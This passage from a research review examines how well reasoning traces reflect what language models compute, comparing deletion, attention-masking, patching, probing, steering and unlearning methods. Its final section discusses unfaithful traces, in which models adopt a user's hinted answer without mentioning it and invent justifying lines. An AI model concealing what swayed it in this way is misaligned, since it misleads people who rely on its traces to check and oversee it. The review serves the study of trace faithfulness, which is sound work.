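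Each coefficient is the influence of one earlier unit on the later one. Suppose the pens trace has the lines "3×12=36", "36−6=30" and "So 30 pens work", and the question counts as a single unit. Here are invented mean log probabilities for the three lines:

| Text | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Without the question | −2.60 | −0.85 | −0.64 |
| Without line 1 | removed | −0.45 | −0.05 |
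| Without line 2 | −0.10 | removed | −0.94 |

Subtracting each of the lower rows from the first gives the matrix of influences:

| Influence of | on line 1 | on line 2 | on line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 2.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Line 1 | | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Line 2 | | | 0.90 |

Line 1 has almost no influence on line 3, which states the answer. But it influences line 2, which has a large influence on line 3. (A value of 0.90 means that without line 2, the tokens of line 3 are on average only about 41% as probable.) The matrix shows a possible route from line 1 to the answer that a score for the answer alone would not show.

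It doesn't show how much influence travelled along that route, and multiplying 0.40 by 0.90 wouldn't either. The 0.40 means that the model was less likely to write "36−6=30" without line 1, but it doesn't show what the model would have written instead. Each entry measures a direct effect, because all the text between the two units stays in place.

If the researcher deletes each unit once, on its own, there are as many unknowns as measurements, so the coefficients equal the differences in the table. Fitting a model is only useful when the researcher also deletes several units at once. Wei and colleagues interpret the constant as the log probability of a unit with nothing before it. For line 3 the constant is −0.04 − 1.51 = −1.55, but this is an extrapolation, because no run deletes everything before line 3.

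One run of the model gives the probabilities of all later units at once, so it fills a whole row of the matrix. A trace of 100 units with a five-sentence question needs 106 runs to fill 5,450 entries, compared with the 10,000 continuations that resampling would need. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of units, but the total computation grows faster because each run has more text to process. The method requires the probabilities of existing text, so a researcher can't use it through an interface that returns only words, although Wei and colleagues call it a black-box method.

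Averaging over tokens makes the entries depend on the length of the later unit. Suppose that deleting line 1 lowers the probability of the first "36" in line 2 from 0.95 to 0.13 but barely affects the rest of the line, which follows from that "36". The average log-probability then falls by 0.40 if the line has five tokens, but by only 0.10 if the same number appears in a sentence of 20 tokens.

### How well the scores predict the model's behaviour

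Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on traces from four open reasoning models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. The five question sets covered school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH500), questions from 14 subjects (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic).

For each output unit, a method ranks the earlier units by importance. The researchers delete the highest-ranked unit, then the top two, and so on up to 20% of the earlier units, and plot how far the output unit's mean log probability falls. The area under this perturbation curve is larger when deleting the units the method ranked highest lowers the log probability more. The method that scored closest to AttriCoT came from *Thought Anchors* and measures the effect of the same deletions by KL divergence. The table gives AttriCoT's lead over it, calculated from the published areas.

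| Questions | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18% | 19% | 12% | 3% |
| MATH500 | 13% | 16% | 17% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14% | 16% | 11% | 9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 12% | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| ZebraLogic | 1% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

In the last cell, the rival was ahead by 0.2%, well within the margin of error. The study's introduction mentions improvements of up to 15–30% on GSM8K, but the margins over the stronger of the rival method's two versions were 3% to 19%.

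This test scores a ranking by how far the mean log probability falls after deletions. That favours AttriCoT, which ranks units by the same quantity, so no other method can beat it when only one unit is deleted. The test becomes informative from the second deletion onwards, where it shows whether the effects of single deletions roughly add up. AttriCoT's lead is good evidence that it predicts changes in log probability, but weaker evidence that it finds the steps a model relied on in a broader sense.

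The researchers also asked language models to read the trace and rank the units. On GSM8K, AttriCoT's area was 41% to 131% larger than that of the best of these rankings, even though one of the ranking models, GPT-OSS-120B, was far larger than the models that wrote the traces. This agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that models are poor at identifying which steps matter by reading a trace.

### Redundant steps in a linear model

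Adding up single effects fails when two units carry the same information. Suppose the pens trace includes its check again, and consider the mean log probability of "So 30 pens work":

| Text | Mean log probability |
|---|---|
| Complete | −0.04 |
| Without line 2 | −0.05 |
| Without the check | −0.06 |
| Without either | −1.50 |

From the single deletions, AttriCoT gives line 2 an influence of 0.01 and the check 0.02. It then predicts a log probability of −0.07 when both are missing, but the true value is −1.50. Refitting the model with the fourth measurement raises the two influences to about 0.73 each. These are the Shapley values, and they divide the credit sensibly. But the model now predicts that deleting line 2 alone lowers the log probability by 0.73, when the true figure is 0.01. No linear model can fit all four rows. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit and mention logical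 combinations of units as an alternative. An "or" between line 2 and the check would describe this case well.

They also tried doubling the number of runs, using the extra runs to delete random pairs of units. This improved the areas on GSM8K by less than 1%, but the small gain doesn't show that redundancy is rare. With 105 units there are 5,460 pairs, and the extra runs cover only 105 of them, so a particular redundant pair has about a 2% chance of being included.

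Redundancy may also affect the patterns that Wei and colleagues found in the matrices. For DS-Llama-8B, the average influence was 0.21 on GSM8K, where outputs are short, but only 0.03 on GPQA-Diamond, where they are long. A long trace is more likely to repeat what a deleted unit contained. It also has more pairs of units that are far apart, which may lower the average too, since influence fell steeply over the first few steps of distance before levelling off.

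The question's influence was high at the start of the output, fell, and rose again between roughly halfway and four-fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models go back to the question to check an answer, but they have not yet tested this.

### Hiding a sentence instead of deleting it

A language model reads earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, which gives each earlier token a weight. Many attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. Bogdan and colleagues hid a sentence without deleting it by setting every later token's attention to that sentence to zero in all heads. They used KL divergence to measure how much this changed the model's prediction for each later token, and averaged the logarithms of these values over the tokens in each later sentence.

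This too measures a direct effect, but unlike AttriCoT's measure, it also counts shifts in probability among words that the model didn't write. Bogdan and colleagues say the method assumes that next-token predictions reflect a sentence's meaning and that hiding a sentence doesn't make the model behave abnormally. The second assumption is uncertain because models don't normally encounter text with a hidden gap.

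They checked the method against resampling, which depends on neither assumption. For a given later sentence, they counted how often one with much the same meaning appeared in rollouts that kept a step, and subtracted how often one appeared in rollouts that replaced the step. In one problem about the digits in page numbers, the model wrote "So, the difference is 187 − 98 = 89". This raised the chance of the next sentence, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", by 0.24. An earlier sentence adding up the number of 4s lowered the chance of a late recheck of the 4s by 0.22. An influence can therefore be negative when one step makes another unnecessary.

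The two methods agreed only weakly. Across 20 traces, the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.20, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For pairs of sentences fewer than five apart, it was 0.34. Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement substantial, given that resampling measures total effects and contains random noise. They expected better agreement at short distances because fewer intervening sentences can carry indirect effects.

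Some of the agreement could also come from distance alone. If both methods tend to give neighbouring sentences higher scores, their rankings will correlate even if they rank those neighbours differently. Comparing only pairs of sentences the same distance apart would remove this effect. The uncorrected correlation is too low to treat the two methods as interchangeable for any particular pair of sentences.

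In the earlier problem about the binary digits of 66666, for example, sentence 12 is the model's decision to check its first result, 20. Sentence 43 notes that the new method gives 19. Sentence 65 is a question about why the results differ, and sentence 66 gives a possible explanation, that leading zeros don't count. Hiding sentence 12 had an especially strong effect on sentences 43 and 66, and hiding sentence 43 had one on sentence 65. Bogdan and colleagues interpret these links as self-correction, in which two conflicting results lead the model to look for an explanation.

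The interpretation is plausible, and measuring only each step's effect on the answer would reveal little of this structure. But the evidence comes from one trace, and a person reading that trace would probably draw much the same links. A stronger test would be to predict links in new traces before measuring them, and to count how many strong links have no obvious explanation.

### Receiver heads

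Bogdan and colleagues also measured attention without altering it. For each attention head, they calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread their attention fairly evenly, but some, which the researchers call receiver heads, concentrated it on a few sentences. The same heads tended to do this on different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the data. These heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and little to calculations.

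Attention weights take very little computation to collect, but a model can attend to a sentence even when its predictions don't depend on that sentence. The attention a sentence received from receiver heads had a correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in the resampling experiment. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets. Attention to later sentences is split across more text, but those sentences are closer to the ones that follow. Bogdan and colleagues made only a small correction for this, though they found no sign that it changed their conclusions.

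They tested whether receiver heads matter by switching them off. With all 1,920 heads on, the model solved 64.1% of a set of mathematics problems. It solved 27.7% with the 512 strongest receiver heads off, and 37.3% with 512 other heads from the same layers off. With 256 heads off, the figures were 48.8% and 52.7%, too close to distinguish. Receiver heads thus seem somewhat more important than others, but the difference is clear only when switching them off more than halves the model's accuracy. The experiment also doesn't test the sentences that these heads attend to, which could matter much more or less than the heads do.

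### Blocking information only at decision points

Hiding a sentence from everything after it affects hundreds of later tokens. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (Chang, 2026) instead blocks information only at a few points where the model seems to be making a decision. The method divides a trace into chunks of 16 tokens and picks eight such points, called pivots. A token makes a good pivot if the model's predictions are spread over many options, the top two options are close in probability, and the predictions just before and after it differ.

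At each pivot, the method stops that one token from attending to one earlier chunk, then measures how the predictions change. It also gives the change a sign. Chang takes the difference between the model's predictions at the first and last pivots as the direction of the trace. A chunk scores positively if blocking it moves the predictions away from that direction, and negatively if blocking it moves them towards it. The final score is

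score of a chunk = sum over pivots of (importance of the pivot × relevance of the chunk × directional effect)

where the relevance is high if blocking the chunk makes the model's first choice at the pivot less likely.

A chunk with a low score may still have had influence. Suppose a pivot comes right after "36−6=30" and the method blocks "3×12=36". The tokens of "36−6=30" already contain information from "3×12=36", and the pivot can still attend to them. AttriCoT avoids this because the model processes all the later text again without the deleted unit, although the wording of that text stays the same.

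It is also unclear what the direction represents. The predictions at a pivot are only for the next token, so if the first pivot comes before a number and the last before the word "So", the direction may mostly reflect the difference between numbers and connecting words rather than any change in the reasoning. Chang found that other ways of estimating the direction gave nearly identical rankings, but this shows only that the result is stable.

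In tests on four small reasoning models, the top 5% of chunks accounted for 23% to 28% of the total influence, which Chang describes as sharply concentrated. This is less striking than it first appears, because random scores would also be somewhat concentrated. If the scores were drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, the top 5% would hold about 15% of the total.

Chang also tested whether blocking the passages that the method associates with each pivot had a larger effect than blocking random passages of the same length. It did in 355 of 500 competition problems, which is clearly better than chance. But the random passages could come from anywhere in the trace, so if the associated passages tend to be closer to their pivots, distance could explain some of the difference.

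The rankings depend heavily on the number of pivots. With four pivots instead of eight, the ranking correlated only 0.34 with the original. Agreement with other methods was moderate at best: 0.30 for a method that blanks out each chunk and 0.04 for Chang's version of activation patching. These methods measure different things, so they needn't agree, but someone who wants a short list of important passages would get a different list from each.

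### Dependence or familiar wording?

AttriCoT relies on the log probability of text, which can be high simply because the text is fluent. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, examined this problem in a different setting. Developers sometimes have a model write several solutions and keep the one with the highest model confidence, averaged over all the tokens. Kim and Kim sampled ten solutions per question and recalculated the confidence by having the model score each step after seeing the question but none of the earlier steps.

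If the confidence scores reflected how well the steps followed from one another, the selected solutions should have become less accurate. Averaged over five sets of questions and three confidence measures, accuracy went from 48.7% to 49.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 29.1% to 28.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Shuffling the steps or scoring them with a model of only 0.5 billion parameters also made little difference.

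Breaking the links probably made no difference for the third model, Phi-3.5-mini, either. Its reported average accuracy falls from 38.8% to 31.9%, but the fall is probably due to a copying error, because four of the five accuracies behind the 38.8% are identical to Qwen's, and the results for shuffling list Phi's starting average as 31.9%.

The experiment measures which solution is chosen, so it doesn't show that the confidence scores stayed the same. Breaking the links could lower the confidence in all ten solutions by a similar amount without changing which one is chosen. In some cases, choosing by confidence was also only slightly more accurate than choosing at random, so there was little advantage to lose. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy with Phi's solutions was 24.9% when choosing by confidence and 23.9% when choosing at random.

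AttriCoT is less exposed to this problem because it compares the same unit with and without an earlier one, so the unit's own fluency cancels out. Kim and Kim propose a similar correction, which takes the ordinary score and subtracts half of the score calculated without the question or earlier steps. It raised average accuracy only slightly, from 38.7% to 39.1%.

Subtraction doesn't remove the effect of repeated wording. If a model writes "Let me check the number of pens" twice, the first sentence makes the second more predictable even if the model uses nothing from it. Deleting the first would lower the second's log probability, so AttriCoT would record an influence. A paraphrase control would reveal this, because rewording the first sentence would lower the log probability by about as much as deleting it.

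### Steps that are vectors

Some experimental models reason in vectors (lists of numbers). Nobody can read or reword these vectors, but a researcher can replace one and see what changes. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* with two designs, Coconut and CODI. Coconut feeds the model's last internal vector back in as its next input instead of choosing a word. CODI trains a model to match the internal values of one that reasons in text.

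Each model took six vector steps, and the researchers set one step to zero at a time. For several models, this changed around 10% to 20% or more of the answers to school word problems. It mostly changed fewer than 10% of the answers to commonsense questions. The effect varied by step and was often largest for the middle steps.

To trace influence between steps in models that reason in vectors, researchers set one step's vector to zero and measured how the model's predictions for the correct answer changed when read out at a later step. They compared the results with those of models that reason in up to six steps of text. The strongest links mostly ran from one step to the next in the text models, but often skipped steps in the vector models. In Coconut, one of the vector models, they frequently ran from an early step directly to the last.

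The comparison may exaggerate the difference. The researchers represented each text step by the internal vector at its last token, so the step's other tokens may still have been available to later steps, whereas a vector step has no other tokens. The links also show changes in the predicted answer at each step, which may not match changes in the step's content. A strong link from the first vector to the last could therefore mean that the first vector's contribution passed through the steps in between but affected the predicted answer only at the end.

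## Does a changed answer show that the model computed with the step?

Researchers can alter either the words of a written reasoning step or the model's internal values at the place where it wrote the step. The two tests sometimes give different results. Editing the words shows how the model responds to altered text, but researchers usually want to know what it did with the original text.

Suppose a researcher changes "3×12=36" to "3×12=38" and the model's answer changes from 30 to 32. The altered line influenced the new answer, but the model may not have used the original line. In the original run, it may have computed 30 directly from the question. In the second run, it may have used the altered line only because that line conflicted with its own result.

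Even if the answer stays at 30, the model may have used the line in the original run. It may have corrected the wrong number after the edit, as with the planted mistakes in earlier experiments. It may also hold the same information in its internal values at other positions, which editing this line doesn't affect.

### Patching a stated step

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran both tests on the same problems. Each problem lists facts about made-up names, so the model cannot know them from training. In an invented example, the facts are "The friend of Dax is Wug", "The boss of Wug is Tiv" and "The boss of Zup is Mip". Asked who the boss of Dax's friend is, the model writes "Step 1: Wug", "Step 2: Tiv" and "Answer: Tiv". The actual problems took two to six steps.

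To test the first step, the researchers change one fact in a copy of the problem, so that Dax's friend is Zup. They run the model on the copy and save its internal values at the word "Zup" in step 1. They then rerun the model on the original problem and replace its internal values in one layer at the word "Wug" with the saved ones. The text still reads "Wug", but a model that relies on its internal values at that position should now answer Mip.

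Because there is one predicted answer, this is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, which general damage to the model could also cause. According to Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, earlier patching studies, including *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026), measured only how far performance fell compared with controls.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, which solved 224 of 250 problems in the required format.

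| Intervention | Answers that switched to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Edit the name in the text of the step | 88.2% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt, then write the whole trace again | 83% |
| Patch the stated step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patch the same values at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |

In another control, the researchers patched in a name from an unrelated problem, and the model gave that name as its answer only 1% to 15% of the time. Most stated steps therefore carry their content into the answer. On matched items, text editing switched the answer more often than patching did, by 11.4 percentage points. Only the text edit switched the answer in 111 cases, and only the patch did in 14. The researchers conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its steps, and they recommend treating text-editing scores as upper bounds.

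The patches may account for part of this gap. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the 83% for patching the prompt as the most that patching could achieve, but the text edit beat it. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still read it, whereas a text edit removes it from every layer at that position. The researchers also had to cut patches short when the two names had different numbers of tokens. (They write that patching the steps reaches about 96% of the ceiling, but 76.9 divided by 83 is about 93%.)

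The effect of a patch also depends on the layer. Patching at layer 4 switched 78.3% of answers, but the effect had disappeared by layer 20 of 36. The researchers attribute this to information from the step having already reached later tokens. A failed patch can therefore mean that the model had already used the step rather than ignored it.

The gap between the two tests was 20.2 points on two-step problems and 6.6 points on six-step problems. The patching rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every length, so the gap narrowed because text edits worked less often on longer problems.

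The results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B are more concerning. Patching switched 54.8% of its answers, and text editing switched 67.6%. The patching rate fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step problems, while the text-editing rate stayed 9 to 19 points above it. But the model produced usable traces for only 120 of the 250 problems, and the reported margin of error implies fewer than three tested steps per trace. Most of the usable problems must have been short, so the 29.7% figure probably comes from few problems. The authors also caution that they tested only two small models from one family on an artificial task, and that mathematics or programming may give different results.

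### When a text edit understates a step's role

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to add two three-digit numbers, using 256 traces with identical wording, such as "204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 = 644, 644 + 3 = 647". When they changed one number in a trace, the model's next result followed from the changed number 39.3% of the time on average.

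For the second addition in the trace, the rate was only 21.1%. The researchers then altered the internal values at the same position instead of the text. When they altered layers 5 to 19, the model mostly gave the result that followed from the change, but when they altered earlier or later layers, it mostly gave the original result. The same step could therefore look important or unimportant depending on which layer they altered.

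They suspected that the model was directing its attention away from the altered number. To test this, they recorded attention weights from 20 other sums and forced the model to use those weights while it read the edited trace. The table shows how often the second addition followed the altered number, with 604 as the example.

| Alteration | Result follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| First 604 only | 9.4% |
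| Second 604 only | 21.1% |
| Second 604, with attention from unedited traces | 73.3% |
| Second 604, with attention from edited traces | 14.7% |
| Both copies of 604 | 100% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that measuring a step can change how the model uses it. With its usual attention, the model relied heavily on the second copy, but the edit reduced that reliance. The control with attention from edited traces makes it unlikely that borrowed attention weights alone caused the jump to 73.3%.

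In the last row of the table, both copies are changed to 704. The model followed the change every time, even though "204 + 400 = 704" is still a false sum, so it seems to have reacted more to the disagreement between the copies than to the error in arithmetic. The problem of redundant steps thus also arises between two numbers a few characters apart. The lookup task probably avoids this problem because its traces usually state each name once before the model uses it.

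A text-editing score is therefore not a reliable upper bound. It is not a reliable lower bound either, because the effect of borrowed attention varied between steps. At the line that states the sum, attention from unedited traces made the model follow the altered number less often. Kang and colleagues suspect that borrowed attention also does some damage.

They also let the model continue freely after an edit and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73.3% the model openly corrected the error, and in 3.3% it carried the error through to a wrong answer. Both outcomes suggest that the model was using its trace, although only the second changes the answer. In the remaining 23.3% it reached the right total without first acknowledging the error. One continuation got the correct total for 252 + 175 by writing "252 + 500 - 325". The model probably could not have chosen 325 unless it already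 had the total, or at least the original numbers, from somewhere other than the altered step.

### Is the answer there before the trace begins?

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied when a model computes each value in a problem. A typical problem is "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", and the model writes out the equations until it reaches A=6. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a variable's value from the model's activations at one position and layer.

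Before Qwen2.5-7B began its trace, the best probe identified A correctly 17.9% of the time and B 50.5%. During the trace, the best probes identified each at least 97% of the time. Eight other models showed the same pattern. A variable that the answer didn't require never became easy for probes to identify, which suggests that the model didn't calculate everything in advance.

The researchers counted a value as computed once a probe reached 90% accuracy. The probe for B in Qwen2.5-32B reached 67.4%, so they counted B as not yet computed, although the model had evidently computed part of it. A more complex classifier might also find values that a linear probe misses.

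They supported the probes with patching, which replaced the internal values for one equation, four layers at a time, with values from a problem with a different answer. Patches late in the trace often switched the final answer to that of the other problem, but patches in the question hardly ever did. For Qwen2.5-7B, each result depended mainly on the most recent equation that stated the value it needed.

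This is good evidence that the model wasn't retrieving a finished answer stored in the question. It doesn't show how much the question shaped the trace, because the researchers kept the trace's wording fixed. When they patched the question, the line "A=1+5" still appeared just before the answer. Kudo and colleagues explicitly exclude the question's influence on the trace from their study.

They conclude that the traces are faithful, at least in this controlled setting, which they designed so that the models would need a trace. They cite another researcher's work in which a probe could predict some answers before the trace began, and suggest that factual or common-sense knowledge was enough to answer those questions. Their result is compatible with the signs of early answers in Kang and colleagues' experiment, because a model may be able to add two three-digit numbers without writing anything.

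### Steering a model towards or away from a step

Zhao and colleagues tried to change whether a model uses a step without changing any words. They averaged the internal values at the last token of steps with high True-Thinking Scores, then subtracted the corresponding average for steps with low scores. They call the result the TrueThinking direction. Adding it to the internal values of a step's tokens should make the model use the step more, and subtracting it should make the model use the step less.

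For the engagement test, Zhao and colleagues took cases where the model answered correctly despite an altered step. They added the direction to that step and counted how often the answer became wrong. For the disengagement test, they took cases where an altered step had caused a wrong answer, subtracted the direction, and counted how often the right answer returned. The table gives the results on MATH, with directions calculated from a different set of competition problems. Each figure comes from whichever layer worked best.

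| Model | Engagement: random direction | Engagement: TrueThinking | Disengagement: random direction | Disengagement: TrueThinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 2.0% | 49.8% | 30.2% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 5.0% | 14.0% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Nemotron | 21.5% | 59.5% | 44.6% | 56.3% |

The engagement results are clearly better than chance, especially for Qwen. For disengagement, a random direction of the same size often worked nearly as well. Zhao and colleagues describe their direction as far stronger than random vectors, which fits Qwen's results but not Llama's. Perhaps almost any disturbance at an altered step makes the model less likely to follow that step.

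The engagement test also counts any wrong answer as a success, even one that comes from confusion. Counting only the answer that follows from the altered step, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did, would exclude most such cases.

In a third experiment, the researchers added the direction to correct self-checks that the model had ignored in favour of earlier errors. At the best layer, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases. Confusion is an unlikely explanation here, because disrupting a correct check should not help. The model could evidently use these checks, even though it had not done so without the added direction.

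Steering the model towards a step also raised attention to that step by 193% on average, while steering it away from a step lowered attention to it by 32.3%. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that attention partly determines whether an altered number has an effect.

### Unlearning a step

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, alter the model's parameters instead of the text or the internal values of one run. They score a step as follows:

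1. Stop the trace just before the step, have the model answer immediately, and record the average log probability of the answer's tokens.
2. Train a copy of the model to be less likely to write the step at that point, with a penalty for changing its predictions elsewhere.
3. Give the copy the same partial trace and record the log probability it assigns to the same answer.
4. Take the size of the difference as the step's credit.

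If the average log probability of the answer is −0.5 in the original model and −2.0 in the copy, the step's credit is 1.5. The later steps stay fixed, so the model cannot correct an error in them.

Neither measurement includes the step in the input. The credit therefore measures whether the same parameters support both writing the step and giving the answer, not whether the model uses the step after writing it. These can differ greatly. If a model can reach 30 only by reading "3×12=36", its forced answer before that line is a guess, and the credit measures how much that guess depends on the parameters that support writing the line. Like the True-Thinking Score, the credit also drops the sign of the change.

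Unlearning one step may also damage the model's other abilities. The team tested the model on 25 unrelated problems and found similar accuracy whether they had unlearned high-credit or low-credit steps, so general damage is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups. But unlearning "3×12=36" could still weaken closely related multiplications, which unrelated problems might not reveal. The team acknowledges that the score's reliability depends on how selectively the step is unlearned.

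They then used the scores in training. Retraining a model for every step takes too much computation to do continuously, so they labelled the steps of 1,000 correct traces and trained a second model to predict which steps have high credit. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded short correct answers more than long ones. They reinforced low-credit steps less when a correct trace did better than others for the same question, and didn't penalize high-credit steps when it did worse, usually because it was long.

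The 7-billion-parameter model's average response on six sets of mathematics problems shrank from 6,557 tokens to 2,491, while its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.9%. Most of that accuracy gain probably didn't come from the step scores, because an earlier method with the same kind of length reward but no step scores reached 73.7% with 4,233 tokens. Another method, which scores steps by attention, reached 73.1% with 2,922 tokens.

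Li and colleagues also replaced unlearning with text perturbation in the style of Zhao and colleagues, using a smaller model. Accuracy was similar, but responses were somewhat longer. The scores help shorten traces, but a signal can work well in training without accurately measuring what the model computed with each step.

### Keeping the response and changing the prompt

None of these tests shows why the model wrote a step. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) study this by keeping the whole response fixed and changing the prompt, in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They gave two models posts about moral conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. One version of the prompt added "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

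The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In a sample of 500 responses from each model, the researchers found explicit mentions of the suggestion in 4 of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's. The researchers searched by keyword before reading, so these are minimum counts.

To see how the suggestion worked, they ran the same response under both prompts and compared the models' predictions at every token. The response's words are identical in both runs, so any difference must come through internal values. This complements the experiment in which Macar and colleagues copied hinted traces into prompts without the hint, which measured only the words' influence.

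The researchers then patched internal values between the two runs at the question that followed the suggestion and at filler tokens in the response, such as line breaks and punctuation. This removed 16.2% of the difference in predictions for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, several times as much as patching random tokens did. Over four-fifths of the difference remained, though Im and colleagues call the part removed a substantial share of the suggestion's influence.

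In one case, patching in values from the run without the suggestion made Gemma more likely to describe the author as feeling "guilt" and less likely to write "suspicious". A small shift in wording like this could later affect the answer. The study covers only one kind of suggestion and two small models, so we don't know how often line breaks and punctuation carry such influence.

### What influence implies about faithfulness

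Many researchers would call a trace unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the trace did not mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reproduced this pattern with three small models. In every setting, when the model switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% of the traces left out the hint. But they argue that such traces may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a model's computation is spread over many components and any readable account has to leave most of it out.

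They applied two other tests to the traces that had failed the hint test. Replacing the whole trace with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Making one Llama model unlearn individual steps changed its answer for at least half of the eligible traces. They also report that a trace can carry part of a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint.

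These results are strong evidence that such traces have some effect, but much weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a false justification can also influence an answer. In the earlier example, the model invented the line about two more faulty pens to fit the user's note, and that line could pass both tests.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. This chance rose with the number of responses, reaching nearly 90% for a Gemma model with 16 responses when the hint was a professor's opinion. They take the increase as a sign that the model was leaving the hint out for brevity. But the chance would rise with more responses even if each one was unlikely to mention the hint. If each response has a 5% chance of mentioning it, 16 independent responses have a 56% chance of including a mention, while someone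 who reads only one response would still see no mention 95% of the time.

The authors answer part of this objection by pointing out that extra samples hardly helped when the hint was in the formatting or metadata. That shows a real difference between kinds of hint, but it also means that their own test gives little support to the claim that the traces were merely incomplete for formatting and metadata hints.

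Their distinction is still worth keeping because an omission and a false statement are different faults. A developer who wants to know which calculation produced a wrong total can use an incomplete trace if the steps it contains influenced the answer. For someone checking whether a user's suggestion swayed the model, omitting the suggestion is a serious failure, whatever we call it. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful, and they recommend combining several kinds of test. Im and colleagues' results support that advice because a suggestion can affect both the words of a trace and the internal values behind them without appearing in the text.
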